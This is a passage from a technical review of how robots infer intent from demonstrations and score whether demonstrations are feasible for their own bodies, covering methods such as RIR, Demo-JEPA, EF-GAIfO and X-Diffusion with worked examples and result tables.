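The score estimates the probability of the demonstration given the program, which is what Bayes' rule needs. Zandonati and colleagues split it by strategy:

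P(τ | E) = Σ P(π | E) · P(τ | π, E),

where τ is the demonstrated motion, E is the program, and the sum runs over the strategies π that would complete the task. Both factors follow the Boltzmann choice model, with low cost taking the place of high reward. The demonstrator probably chooses a cheap strategy, and probably carries it out with a cheap motion.

Whether a strategy was efficient depends on what else would have worked, so the planner also has to consider strategies the demonstrator didn't use. In one of the paper's examples, a blue box occupies the top right corner of a table. The demonstrator moves it away and puts a red circle there. One program for this is "put the red circle in the corner", and another is "move the blue box to the left, then put the red circle in the corner".

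Suppose that moving an object has a cost of 2 and β = 1. The demonstrator can't put the circle in the corner while the box is there, so moving both objects is the lowest-cost strategy under either program. Both programs give that strategy a probability close to 1, so the preference for short programs favours the first.

Suppose the box had started at the bottom of the table and the demonstrator had still moved it before the circle. Under the first program, moving only the circle would have had a cost of 2 instead of 4, so the probability of the demonstrated strategy would have been exp(−4) / [exp(−2) + exp(−4)], or 0.12. Under the second program, that probability would still have been close to 1, about eight times as high. If the robot had scored only the strategy it saw, the two programs would have scored the same in both scenes.

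The idea that a demonstrated movement may only clear a path, and so isn't part of the goal, is older than RIR. VentureBeat's *Researchers teach robots to use inference to complete complex tasks* describes a system trained on 12 tasks and tested on 12 others, with four demonstrations of each. In one demonstration, someone moved a sugar box out of the way. The system didn't include that movement in the goal, and the robot didn't touch the sugar box in a kitchen where it was already out of the way.

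The score also has to favour constraints that take no extra effort to satisfy. Dropping a spatula into a pot upright takes about as much effort as dropping it in upside down, so effort alone can't show that the demonstrator wanted it upright. RIR therefore estimates how often a motion would satisfy the constraint by accident. Suppose that one in five of the planner's motions for "put the spatula in the pot" leave it upright. The program "put the spatula in the pot upright" spreads its probability over only that fifth, so each upright demonstration is five times as probable under it. Three upright demonstrations favour the stricter program by a factor of 125, while a single upside-down demonstration reduces the stricter program's probability to zero.

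A program gets the same credit for describing a coincidence. If the task is to move an object to the top of the table and the demonstrator happens to use the top right corner, the program that mentions the corner scores higher. Only a demonstration that ends elsewhere along the top can rule that program out, so varied demonstrations are particularly useful to this method.

RIR is equally strict about failed attempts. If someone holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down somewhere else, RIR gives the program "put the mug on the coaster" a probability of zero. Zandonati and colleagues accept this strictness because it makes scoring much faster. RIR can still learn from a person who first puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake. But it could not learn "keep the cup upright" from the joystick user who tilts the cup every time, even if its planner knew exactly what that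 user could do.

### Tests on a simulated table

The first test used a simulated table, seen from above, where a dot picks up and moves coloured shapes. A person controlled the dot to demonstrate 35 tasks. Of these, 25 were mainly spatial, such as "move the smallest object to the centre", and 10 added logic. In one of those 10, the circles belong at the top right if the scene contains a triangle; otherwise, the boxes belong there. The robot then had to do each task with three new sets of objects, each in five arrangements.

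The comparison system used the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and received the same scene description. It could revise its programs but got no scores from the planner.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with scoring | Success without scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With added logic | 3 | 24% | 14% |

On the spatial tasks, two extra demonstrations raised success by 28 percentage points with scoring and by only 4 without it. The scoring therefore seems to let the system use additional demonstrations. The evidence is weaker for the tasks with added logic, where the difference of about 10 points has a standard error of about 6.

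A robot can complete a task without finding the right program. Zandonati and colleagues report programs that were too specific, such as one that named the top right corner when any top corner would do. They therefore also measured how often the program matched the true task, and asked 23 people to describe the tasks after watching the same videos. RIR identified more tasks from three demonstrations than people did from one, but fewer than people did from three.

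These results measure how much scoring helps, but not the advantage over behaviour cloning. Zandonati and colleagues left behaviour cloning out of the 2D test, arguing that it can't generalise at all from one to three demonstrations.

### Tests on a real arm

The 2026 revision of the paper added four longer tasks on a seven-joint Franka arm. The arm had to sort blocks into bowls of matching colour, put away fruit and then utensils, put utensils in a cup and cans in a box, and stack blocks in rainbow order. Each demonstration lasted two to four minutes. The new scenes contained unfamiliar objects, new layouts and clutter.

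RIR found the right program in 75% of trials, with either one or three demonstrations. The successful trials always came from the same three tasks, so the 75% is weak evidence of how often the method would work on other tasks. Success in new scenes was 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three. The additional demonstrations improved details of the programs, such as which objects they selected. With three demonstrations but no scoring, the system never found the right program. Its 10% success rate came from wrong programs that happened to satisfy the task.

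The paper's abstract reports gains of 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The gain with three is much smaller than the 47-point difference between 57% and 10%. The abstract may be comparing RIR with a stronger alternative, since the version without scoring improved when its prompt left out the scene description. The vision-language model had apparently been fitting its programs too closely to that description.

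All these success rates measure whether the planned behaviour satisfied the task in a computer reconstruction of the scene. The real arm sometimes failed to carry out a plan that had passed this check.

### The demonstrator used the robot's own body

People demonstrated the real-world tasks by steering the robot arm with a virtual-reality headset, so every demonstration used the robot's own gripper and was something the robot could do. The experiments test whether a robot can infer intent and generalise to new scenes, but not whether it can do so when its capabilities differ from the demonstrator's.

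RIR also depends on this arrangement in two ways. It tracks objects using the gripper's recorded state, assuming that a grasped object moves with the gripper and everything else stays still. A video of a human hand contains no such record. The score also covers only strategies made of the robot's own skills, which are picking up, placing and dropping one object at a time. Carrying three cups together in one hand doesn't fit any such strategy, so that demonstration would have zero probability under every program.

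A version for human demonstrators could use two planners, one that scores programs using a model of the person's body and one that carries out the highest-scoring program using a model of the robot's. This would keep the options available to the person separate from what the robot can do. GenEA, the model of human judgements, already scores goals with a simulated human body, but that work didn't connect it to a robot. Ma, Huang and Shangguan (2026) start from human demonstrations. Their system infers the person's intent, makes a symbolic plan and generates the robot's own motion, even if the objects start in different places. They describe their results, on tasks with several objects, as preliminary.

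### Demonstrations as future states

*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) transfers a task from one robot arm to a different one without writing a program. It treats a video of the first arm as a series of states to reach and predicts what each would look like for the second arm, which then plans its own motion to reach them.

The system compares states using the output of V-JEPA 2.1, a network that turns video frames into compact numerical descriptions. This network learned to predict such descriptions instead of individual pixels, so it has less reason to record details like lighting. Demo-JEPA adds two parts to it:

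- The *goal predictor* receives two frames of the demonstration, one slightly later than the other, and the robot's current camera image. It compares the frames with each other to see what changed, and compares the first one with the robot's image to relate the two bodies. It then predicts a description of the robot's own scene after the same change.
- The *world model* predicts how the description of the robot's scene will change if the robot takes a given series of actions. It is a learned version of the robot's dynamics.

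To choose actions, the robot solves

a* = argmin d(F(z, s, a), g),

where z describes the current image, s is the state of the robot's joints, a is a series of actions, F is the world model, g is the predicted goal and d measures distance. The robot samples many series of actions, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, and samples again around them. After several rounds it carries out the first action and looks at the scene again. It moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when its scene is close enough to the current goal, so a slower arm doesn't fall behind the video.

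The goal predictor trains on pairs of videos in which both arms do the same task. It learns to predict the later frame of the second arm's video by reducing the squared error. In simulation, He and colleagues produced the pairs by making a Franka arm replay the gripper path of a Sawyer arm. For the real experiments, they recorded a UR5e arm and a Franka arm separately and used another network to match frames at the same stage of the task.

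The robot needs only one video of a new task, but it needs a lot of data beforehand. The table shows how much data each part required.

| Setting | Goal predictor | Training with the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 13,444 trajectories, 86 tasks | 8,324 trajectories, 39 tasks |
| Real arms | 4,508 trajectories, 22 tasks | 3,903 trajectories, 19 tasks |

Training took ten and a half days on eight A100 processors, including seven days for the initial world model. This much training is worthwhile only if the robot goes on to learn many tasks.

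### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

He and colleagues compared Demo-JEPA with two other methods given the same numbers of tasks and trajectories. VPP bases its actions on features from a video prediction model, while XSkill matches parts of the demonstration to a set of learned skills. Some test tasks appeared in both kinds of training data. Others appeared only in the videos, so the robot had no record of the actions they required, and the rest appeared in neither. They ran 30 attempts per task in simulation and 20 on the real arm.

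The last column shows the same planner's results when it received true future states instead of predicted ones, taken from a Franka arm doing the task. A robot wouldn't have the true states in practice.

| Setting | Training data for the test tasks | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill | True future states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Videos and actions | 31% | 47% | 39% | 34% |
| Simulation | Videos only | 45% | 28% | 17% | 55% |
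| Simulation | None | 36% | 4% | 3% | 42% |
| Real arm | Videos and actions | 43% | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Real arm | Videos only | 55% | 53% | 40% | 58% |
| Real arm | None | 25% | 0% | 5% | 28% |

Demo-JEPA did worse than VPP on tasks the robot had practised, but much better on tasks it had never seen. On the real arm, Demo-JEPA succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts (25%) at unseen tasks, compared with two for XSkill and none for VPP. On the real tasks that appeared only in videos, it beat VPP by only one attempt out of 40.

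Translating between bodies was essential. When the planner aimed directly for the states in the other arm's video, it failed on every task. With translated goals, its results were within about ten percentage points of those with true future states, except on the familiar real tasks, where the gap was 12 or 13 points.

He and colleagues also gave the predicted goals to a diffusion policy, a network that outputs actions directly instead of searching for them. On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that appeared only in videos, compared with 55% for the planner, so the predicted goals are useful without a planner. The planner did better on unseen tasks, succeeding in 36% of attempts in simulation and 25% on the real arm, compared with 18% and 15% for the policy, though the real-arm difference is only four attempts.

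Covering more tasks in the paired videos mattered more than having more videos of each task. In simulation, the success rate on both kinds of task without action data was 27% with a fifth of the videos for every task, but 18% with all the videos for a fifth of the tasks.

The arms in these experiments differed from each other less than a person differs from a robot. The two real arms used the same gripper model, and the simulated Franka could reproduce the Sawyer's gripper path in the training pairs. The experiments therefore show transfer between arms with different joints and appearances, but not from a demonstrator who can do things the robot can't. Using a human demonstrator would also require new pairs of videos, unless the goal predictor worked for a body that wasn't in its training data.

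### Planner skills or a learned world model

RIR needs no training data from the robot, but engineers have to supply the robot's skills and describe when each one applies and what it changes. With only skills for picking up, placing and dropping, it can't close a drawer or press a button. Demo-JEPA did both without anyone defining a skill for them. But its world model describes one robot's dynamics, so a robot with a different body would need its own action data.

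The two systems also keep different parts of a demonstration. RIR's program can leave out a step that only cleared the way, and it can apply to five cups after a demonstration with two. Demo-JEPA follows the video in order, so it would probably try to move the blue box even if the corner were already free. It also cannot repeat a step for additional cups. But Demo-JEPA's predicted states can include anything visible in the video, while RIR can only infer tasks that its relations and constraints can express.

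*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) offers some support for stating the intent explicitly. It tests whether AI agents can infer one of 290 preferences, such as where things belong or in what order to do them, from a few demonstrations. Preferences that an agent had put into words transferred to unfamiliar rooms, but agents that imitated without stating a rule did not generalize beyond the rooms they had learned in.

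### Failures of perception, planning and grasping

In the same benchmark, the strongest models made almost no planning errors on tasks with discrete choices when they were told the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it. The robot experiments show more trouble after the intent is known. RIR's success rate was lower than its rate of finding the right program because the planner often couldn't find a motion in a cluttered scene. Even when given the true future states, Demo-JEPA succeeded in only 28% of attempts on unseen real tasks, so better goal prediction could add little there. He and colleagues identify the world model as the main limit on tasks that require precision.

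Perception can cause errors earlier in the process. RIR uses a vision-language model to name the objects and decide, for example, whether a spoon is in a bowl or on it. The model's answer about containment overrides the measured geometry, so a wrong answer gives the planner a false starting point. The tracker assumes that objects move only when the gripper holds them, so it can miss an object that the arm knocks over during a demonstration. Names can also cause errors, because a search for "orange" returns orange bowls as well as orange blocks. The prompt has to tell the model not to write a program that puts the orange bowl inside itself.

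When the real arm carried out RIR's plans, most of the additional failures happened because the gripper missed or dropped an object. The arm follows the whole plan without checking the result of each step, so it may move an empty gripper to the bowl and continue with the next object. Demo-JEPA observes the scene after every action, which gives it a chance to detect a failed grasp and try again.

Demo-JEPA keeps the same goal until the robot gets close to it, so the robot may go on trying indefinitely if its body can't reach the predicted state. RIR's planner stops after ten strategies or 60 seconds. Stopping doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the planner may have missed a grasp that would have worked.

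## How can a robot tell which demonstrations it could carry out?

A robot can check the demonstrations before it learns from them, so that it doesn't pursue states it will never reach. A *feasibility score* measures how closely the robot could reproduce a given demonstration. With such a score, the three-joint arm could learn mainly from recordings in which the demonstrator carries the book over the stack, and give little weight to those in which the book goes around it.

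### Watching an agent with different moves

Price and Boutilier, in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, studied this problem in the early 2000s. Their learner practises a task by reinforcement learning with its own reward and also watches an expert, the mentor. It sees how the mentor moves from state to state, but not which actions the mentor takes. It estimates the value of each state by

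V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), Σ Pₘ(s′ | s) V(s′) }.

The first option in the braces is the learner's best known action. The second is the mentor's move, where Pₘ(s′ | s) is the probability that the mentor goes from s to s′. The learner can therefore tell that a path leads somewhere good before it has found the actions needed to follow it.

If the learner can't make the mentor's move, the formula overvalues the state, and the learner keeps returning to look for an action it doesn't have. Price and Boutilier address this with a feasibility test. The learner compares the mentor's move with each of its own actions in that state. Once it is statistically confident that none matches, it drops the mentor's move from the formula for that state. Until then, it assumes the move is feasible. If that assumption is wrong, it tends to get corrected, because the inflated value leads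 the learner back to the state, where it gathers the experience required for the test.

In one experiment, agents crossed a 10×10 grid from corner to corner. The mentor could move north, south, east and west, but the learner could only move north, south, north-east and south-west, so it had to go north-east and then south to get one square east. A learner that used the feasibility test reached its best possible rate of success sooner than one that had no mentor. A learner that watched the mentor without using the test got stuck so often that it ended up doing worse than the one with no mentor.

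A yes-or-no test can also make the learner give up too early. In another grid, a river three squares wide lay before the goal. Each step in the river subtracted 0.2 points and reaching the goal added 1, so crossing was worthwhile, but the mentor crossed with eastward moves that the learner couldn't make. Once the learner discovered this, it dropped the mentor's moves and avoided the river from then on. Price and Boutilier therefore added a repair step, in which the learner explores at random around the blocked move for a limited number of visits to find a way back to the mentor's path. With this step, the learner lost points for a while, found a crossing and then quickly settled on the best route.

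*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), a longer account of this work, mentions that a smoother measure could replace the yes-or-no test. Later robot-learning methods have often used such a measure.

### Scoring with an inverse dynamics model

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration between 0 and 1. They use an inverse dynamics model, as in behavioural cloning from observation:

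1. A simulated copy of the robot moves at random, and the model learns from the results.
2. The robot starts in the demonstration's first state.
3. The model proposes an action that leads from the robot's current state towards the next demonstrated state. The robot carries it out, and this step repeats until the demonstration ends.
4. The score depends on the average distance between the robot's states and the demonstrated ones.

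If the average distance is below a lower threshold, the score is 1. If it is above an upper threshold, the score is 0, and between the two thresholds the score falls linearly. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, for example, a demonstration with an average distance of 0.04 gets a score of 0.75. The lower threshold allows for errors in the model, which rarely reproduces even the robot's own trajectories exactly.

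A graded score keeps demonstrations that are slightly beyond the robot's abilities but still useful. However, its accuracy depends on the inverse dynamics model, and an arm that moves at random will rarely do anything like carrying a book over a stack. The model may therefore predict poor actions for a feasible demonstration, and these errors build up as they do in behaviour cloning.

### Scoring by practice

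Later in 2021, Cao and colleagues replaced the inverse dynamics model with a practice problem, which they call a feasibility Markov decision process. The robot starts where the demonstration starts and moves with its own body and dynamics. At each step, it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the state the demonstrator had reached by then. The robot uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that tracks the demonstrations as closely as its body allows. Practice never starts in the middle of a demonstration, because the robot may be unable to get there.

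The remaining tracking error determines the score of a demonstration ξ:

w(ξ) = exp((−Σ γᵗ · d(sₜ, sₜᵈ) − C) / σ).

Here d(sₜ, sₜᵈ) is the distance between the robot's state and the demonstrated state at step t, and γ is a discount factor, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.9. C shifts all the scores, usually so that the best one equals 1, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows.

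Suppose the three-joint arm tries to follow a route around the stack and misses the demonstrated states by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in three successive steps. The discounted errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.29, which add up to 0.54. With C = 0 and σ = 0.2, the score is exp(−0.54/0.2), or about 0.07.

Training then draws examples from each demonstration in proportion to its score. If there are 50 feasible demonstrations with a score of 1 and 500 infeasible ones with a score of 0.07, all equally long, the feasible ones supply 9% of the training examples without scores and about 60% with them. Lowering σ to 0.1 would raise this to 96%, but it would also penalise near misses more heavily, with the score for a total error of 0.1 falling from 0.61 to 0.37.

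The discount is there because errors build up during practice too, and without it every infeasible demonstration would score near zero. But it also means that late errors hardly count. Suppose the robot follows a demonstration perfectly for 50 steps and then misses by a full unit at each of the next 50. The discounted error is only 0.05 and the score is 0.79, even though the robot can't do the second half at all. This could be a serious problem for tasks like shelving a book, where the difficult part comes at the end.

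### Walking robots and the bookshelf

Cao and colleagues tested the score on four simulated bodies. In each test, four demonstrators differed from the learner in one property, such as how far their joints could bend or how much friction their feet had. The two similar demonstrators contributed 50 demonstrations each (25 for the cheetah), and the two dissimilar ones contributed 500 each. The table shows the average total reward.

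| Body | All demonstrations, no score (GAIL) | Close state-following (SAIL) | Inverse dynamics score | Practice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 |
| Walker | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 |
| Cheetah | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

The practice score had the highest average every time, but its lead over the second-highest was not statistically significant for the swimmer (p = 0.116) or the cheetah (p = 0.188). Each average comes from five training runs. SAIL did worse than GAIL, a standard method, on all four bodies. Cao and colleagues attribute this to SAIL following the demonstrated states more strictly, including states the learner can't reach.

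The researchers chose these mixtures so that imitating everything would fail. The results show how much a score can help when most of the data comes from unsuitable bodies. It might help less with a typical dataset. In these tests, the number of demonstrations made little difference compared with which ones the robot used. With a fifth of the data in the same proportions, the practice score still led to rewards of 68 for the swimmer, 3,138 for the walker and 3,273 for the hopper.

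The next test was the bookshelf task, on a simulated arm and a real one. The learner, the arm restricted to three joints, had five demonstrations from the three-joint setting and 43 from the seven-joint one. Over 100 trials, the practice score led to a higher success rate than any other method, and the difference was highly significant. On the real arm, the average reward was slightly above that of the demonstrations (2,746 compared with 2,531), but rewards varied much more (a standard deviation of 2,712 compared with 362). A collision reduced the reward by 10,000 points, so a few collisions could account for much of the spread.

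Five of the 48 recordings came from the learner's own setting, so they were feasible. To measure how much the other 43 contributed, we would also need to test the arm after training it on those five alone.

Practice takes extra time. For the walking robots, it required about 500,000 simulated steps, less than 1% of the 70 million needed for imitation. For the arm, it took about 5,000 steps, about a fifth of the 26,000 needed for imitation.

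### Demonstrators who do the task in different ways

A single practice policy works poorly when demonstrators start in the same place and then take different routes. Suppose the book passes to the left of a lamp in half the recordings and to the right in the other half, and the robot could do either. If the policy's only input is the current state, it has no information about which recording to track. If it learns to go left, every recording that goes right gets a low score. Cao and colleagues partly avoid this by practising separately for each demonstrator, but one person may use both routes.

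Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to earlier filters in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*. Their own filter first sorts the recordings into groups. A network learns to give similar descriptions to clips from the same recording and different descriptions to clips from different recordings, while a clustering step groups recordings whose descriptions are close. For each group, the robot then trains a policy against a discriminator, as in AIRL. If the discriminator classifies a demonstrated move as the robot's, the robot can probably make that move, so the move gets a high score.

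The table compares the methods on different mixtures of demonstrations from similar and dissimilar bodies.

| Body | Similar : dissimilar | No score (GAIL) | Practice score | Groups, then scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 : 1 | 2,926 | 2,947 | 3,259 |
| Hopper | 1 : 50 | 739 | 1,276 | 2,890 |
| Walker | 3 : 40 | 287 | 339 | 1,629 |
| Cheetah | 2 : 1 | 2,389 | 404 | 3,008 |

Sorting the demonstrations before scoring them made a large difference as the share of unsuitable ones grew. In a separate driving task, scoring without sorting did better than no scoring, so both parts of the method contributed. Qiu and colleagues also tried to improve the inverse dynamics model by training it on movements closer to the demonstrations. On the hopper with an even mixture, this raised the reward from 1,547 to 2,287, still below the 2,926 from imitating every demonstration.

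The set-up may explain why the practice score did much worse on the cheetah here than in Cao and colleagues' own test. The learner had full strength in both legs, while every demonstrator had reduced strength in one. A strong leg can always push more gently, so in principle this learner could have reproduced all the recordings. Any low scores must therefore reflect what the robot had failed to learn, not the limits of its body.

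Sorting also has drawbacks. The robot has to train a separate policy for every group, and Qiu and colleagues expect this to become impractical with hundreds of groups. They used five or ten groups and found that having too few made the results less reliable.

### Scoring from the robot's own experience

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, published in October 2026, scores demonstrations while the robot is learning the task. Its method, EF-GAIfO, relies on the fact that anything the robot has just done must be feasible. As the robot practises, a reconstruction network learns to compress each move into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The network becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of moves the robot makes but stays poor at rebuilding others.

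The method then passes the demonstrated moves through the same network. Let e be the error in rebuilding a move. Its weight is

f = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low),

cut off at 0 and 1. A move with an error below τ_low counts fully, and one with an error above τ_high doesn't count at all. The weights determine how much each demonstrated move matters to the discriminator, which in turn supplies the robot's reward. As the robot gets better and tries more things, more of the demonstrations gain weight.

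In the first test, a point had to travel 8 metres without exceeding its speed limit. Half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast for it. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same method without weights and 20% for a version whose weights were designed to detect poor demonstrations. In a second version of the test, only two of five demonstrated paths were feasible. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 100% of trials, the method without weights in 50%, and the version designed to detect poor demonstrations in 20%. The researchers trained 20 policies per method in each version. The 90% has a standard deviation of 30 points, as would happen if 18 policies always succeeded and two always failed.

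The second test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with a gripper, which had to walk up to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot would struggle to copy. In simulation, where the policies were trained, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials and the other two methods in 26 to 42%. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and each of the others in six. The method with the other kind of weights often tilted the robot so far that the gripper hit the ground and couldn't close.

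This is a clearer test of a human-robot mismatch than the earlier experiments, because the demonstrators were people and the learner had four legs. However, the score depends only on the robot's movements, not on terrain, obstacles or contact with objects. If an arm has often moved through empty space to the right of a shelf, that movement would still count as feasible after someone puts a stack of books there.

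### Filters in current use

Many current projects use simpler filters than these. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) used demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers. It computed the joint angles the robot would need, replayed the motions in simulation and discarded every episode that broke the robot's limits. It also discarded any episode whose speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) ever exceeded the dataset's 99th percentile. Such a rule can discard far more than 1% of episodes, because a single abrupt moment removes the whole episode.

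Humanoid robots learn from much larger collections of recorded human motion. In *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024), many of the retargeted motions were implausible for the humanoid, so the researchers trained a simulated version to imitate the whole collection as a way of cleaning the data. *LIMMT* (Guan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead replays each motion in a simulator and subtracts points for physical faults such as floating above the ground, sliding feet and joints that move too fast. Removing the low-scoring motions raised the success rate of one controller from 94.2% to 95.4% and of another from 82.5% to 84.3%. These gains are much smaller than those in the earlier experiments, where up to 98% of the demonstrations came from unsuitable bodies.

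Guan and colleagues also ranked the motions by one fault at a time and removed the worst tenth. Performance improved when they removed the motions that floated most, but fell when they removed the ones that most exceeded the robot's joint speed limits. The controller evidently learned something useful from fast motions that it couldn't copy exactly.

Filtering can also catch errors that have nothing to do with the robot's body. In *Imitating What Works*, Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) track how an object moves in a video of a person, then replay that movement on a simulated arm with eight different grasps. They discard a video only if the arm fails with all eight. The filter removed three to six of the 50 videos for each task, mostly because the computer had lost track of the object. Even so, filtering raised a real arm's success at picking up and placing a bottle from 6 to 16 out of 20.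 Stirring rose from 16 to 20 and pouring from 12 to 13, while drawing stayed at 12.

The choice of grasp mattered even more. When the arm used the filtered videos but picked a stable grasp at random, it succeeded in only 5 of 20 attempts with the bottle and 1 of 20 at drawing. A movement that is feasible with one grasp may be impossible with another, so a single score for the whole demonstration is not enough for choosing a grasp.

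### When no demonstration is feasible

Cao and colleagues usually choose C so that the best demonstration scores 1, even if the robot can't follow it. Suppose the robot can follow none of its three demonstrations, whose discounted errors are 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0. With C = −2.0 and σ = 0.2, the scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.007. The robot will learn mainly from the first demonstration, which would have scored only 0.00005 with C = 0. EF-GAIfO has a similar weakness. It sets its thresholds from the demonstrations' own errors, so the most familiar demonstrations gain weight even if the robot can't copy them. Someone has to check the errors as well as the scores to notice the problem.

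Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that if none of the demonstrations transfer, their robot will learn a random policy. Price and Boutilier's learner is safer here because it has its own reward and can fall back on ordinary reinforcement learning. In one maze, walls blocked all but two of the squares on the mentor's path, and the learner still did slightly better than one without a mentor. An infeasible demonstration can therefore contain useful information, which a strict filter would discard.

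Strict filters can also leave too little data, even when some demonstrations are feasible. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) describes this risk and therefore combines filtering with live feedback to the demonstrator.

### When the feasible demonstrations are poor

A feasibility score does not measure whether a demonstration is worth copying. For example, when the seven-joint arm learns from the three-joint one, every demonstration gets a perfect score, even though the seven-joint arm could take a shorter route.

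A feasibility score may achieve little on its own, as Cao and Sadigh's results show. In their test on a real arm, about 1% of the demonstrations were good and came from the learner's own body, 49.5% were poor and came from the same body, and 49.5% came from a different body. Even if a filter removed everything from the other body, only 2% of the remaining demonstrations would be good. With the feasibility score alone, the average reward was −1,203, about the same as without any score (−1,177). Multiplying the feasibility score by a second score for each demonstration's quality raised the reward to −500. Across their ten tests, the feasibility score alone clearly improved results in one, worsened them in three and changed them little in the other six. However, the quality score requires someone to supply each demonstration's total reward, which the recordings don't contain.

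Guan and colleagues found something similar with human motion. They ranked the motions by physical score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a controller on each. The controller trained on the best-scoring group had a success rate of 94.6%, and the one trained on the worst-scoring group had 92.2%. The highest rate, 96.3%, came from a group in the lower half of the ranking. Guan and colleagues suggest that the best-scoring motions are often slow or nearly still, so the robot learns less from them.

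Even a perfect feasibility filter can keep the wrong demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator carries a book around the stack in 40 recordings, because the book has to stay low, and over the stack by mistake in eight others. The three-joint arm can carry out only the eight mistakes, so the filter keeps those and removes the 40 correct demonstrations. The arm should therefore infer the demonstrator's intent from all 48 recordings before filtering any of them.

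### When "not yet learned" looks like "impossible"

Scores based on practice or experience measure what the robot can do so far. In EF-GAIfO's speed test, feasible demonstrations had an average weight of 0.14 after 100 rounds of training. After 3,000 rounds, they averaged 0.92 and infeasible ones averaged 0.14. Some of the increase may come from EF-GAIfO's schedule, which gradually loosens the thresholds. If the robot had permanently discarded everything below 0.2 after 100 rounds, it would have lost most of what it later learned from. EF-GAIfO avoids this by recalculating the weights throughout training.

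Recalculating the weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because they also influence what the robot tries. A feasible movement unlike anything the robot has done gets a low weight, so the robot has little incentive to attempt it and may never gain the experience that would raise the weight. Price and Boutilier's learner instead treats an untested move as feasible by default, which encourages it to try the move but wastes time if the move is impossible.

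Recording how the tracking error changes during practice may help. If the error is still falling, the robot hasn't reached its limit and should keep the demonstration for now. If it has stopped falling, the robot's body may be the obstacle, but the learning algorithm may also be stuck, as it probably was with the full-strength cheetah. Restarting practice from different random settings, or with only one demonstration to track, can help distinguish the two. A single success shows that the demonstration is feasible, but it may be feasible even if every attempt fails.

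## What can a robot learn from a demonstration it cannot copy?

Suppose the three-joint arm has only recordings in which the demonstrator carries a book around the stack. A strict filter would discard them because the arm can't follow that route, but they still show which book to pick up, where it belongs and, if there are several books, which one goes first.

Discarding imperfect demonstrations can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer a point through a maze, using 50 smooth paths and 5,000 jerky ones from another planner. A policy trained only on the smooth paths reached the goal in 57.5% of 1,000 trials. Training on both kinds raised this to 99.4% but made the motion about twice as jerky. A policy that learned the route from all the paths and the fine motion only from the smooth ones succeeded in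 99.5% of trials and moved as smoothly as the first policy.

### How noise separates the route from the fine motion

These policies are *diffusion policies*, which generate a short series of future actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. To train one, engineers add random noise of a known strength to a demonstrated series of actions, then adjust a network until it can recover the original from the noisy version and the current camera image. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so the policy can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right without averaging the two.

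Strong noise hides small differences between motions but leaves large ones detectable. Suppose a person's hand passes 2 cm lower than the robot's gripper would, and the motion is heading for one of two plates 40 cm apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best possible guess from one noisy position tells hand from gripper 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, this drops to 54%, which is close to chance, but the best guess about the plate is still right 98% of the time.

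Real robot motion suits this method because slow, large movements contain most of the motion's energy. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in every dataset they examined, including one with 2.4 million recordings. The added noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures small, quick movements first. A diffusion policy therefore learns where to go mainly from heavily noised examples, and how to move precisely from lightly noised ones. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained a maze policy using only jerky paths above a certain noise level and only smooth paths below it. The policy still succeeded in 99% of trials and moved just as smoothly.

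### Using human actions only where they resemble the robot's

Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *X-DIFFUSION*, had already used this property to train a robot on human demonstrations, including some that it could not copy. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations by people using one hand, and only five by someone steering the robot. Their method has four steps:

1. *Put both kinds of data in the same form.* Two cameras locate the hand in three dimensions, and the point between the tips of the thumb and index finger stands in for the gripper. The images show only the relevant objects and a few dots marking the hand or gripper, so the two look alike.
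2. *Train a classifier.* It receives a noisy series of actions, the noise level and the current state, and estimates the probability that the actions came from the robot. Training draws equally from both sources, since otherwise the classifier could do well by always answering "human".
3. *Find a threshold for each human series of actions.* The threshold k\* is the lowest noise level at which the classifier gives "robot" a probability of at least 50%.
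4. *Train the policy.* Robot actions count at every noise level, and human actions count only at k\* and above.

If ℓ(A, k) is the policy's error in removing noise of level k from actions A, training minimises

E_robot[ℓ(A, k)] + E_human[1{k ≥ k\*(A)} · ℓ(A, k)],

where E is an average over the examples and the term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

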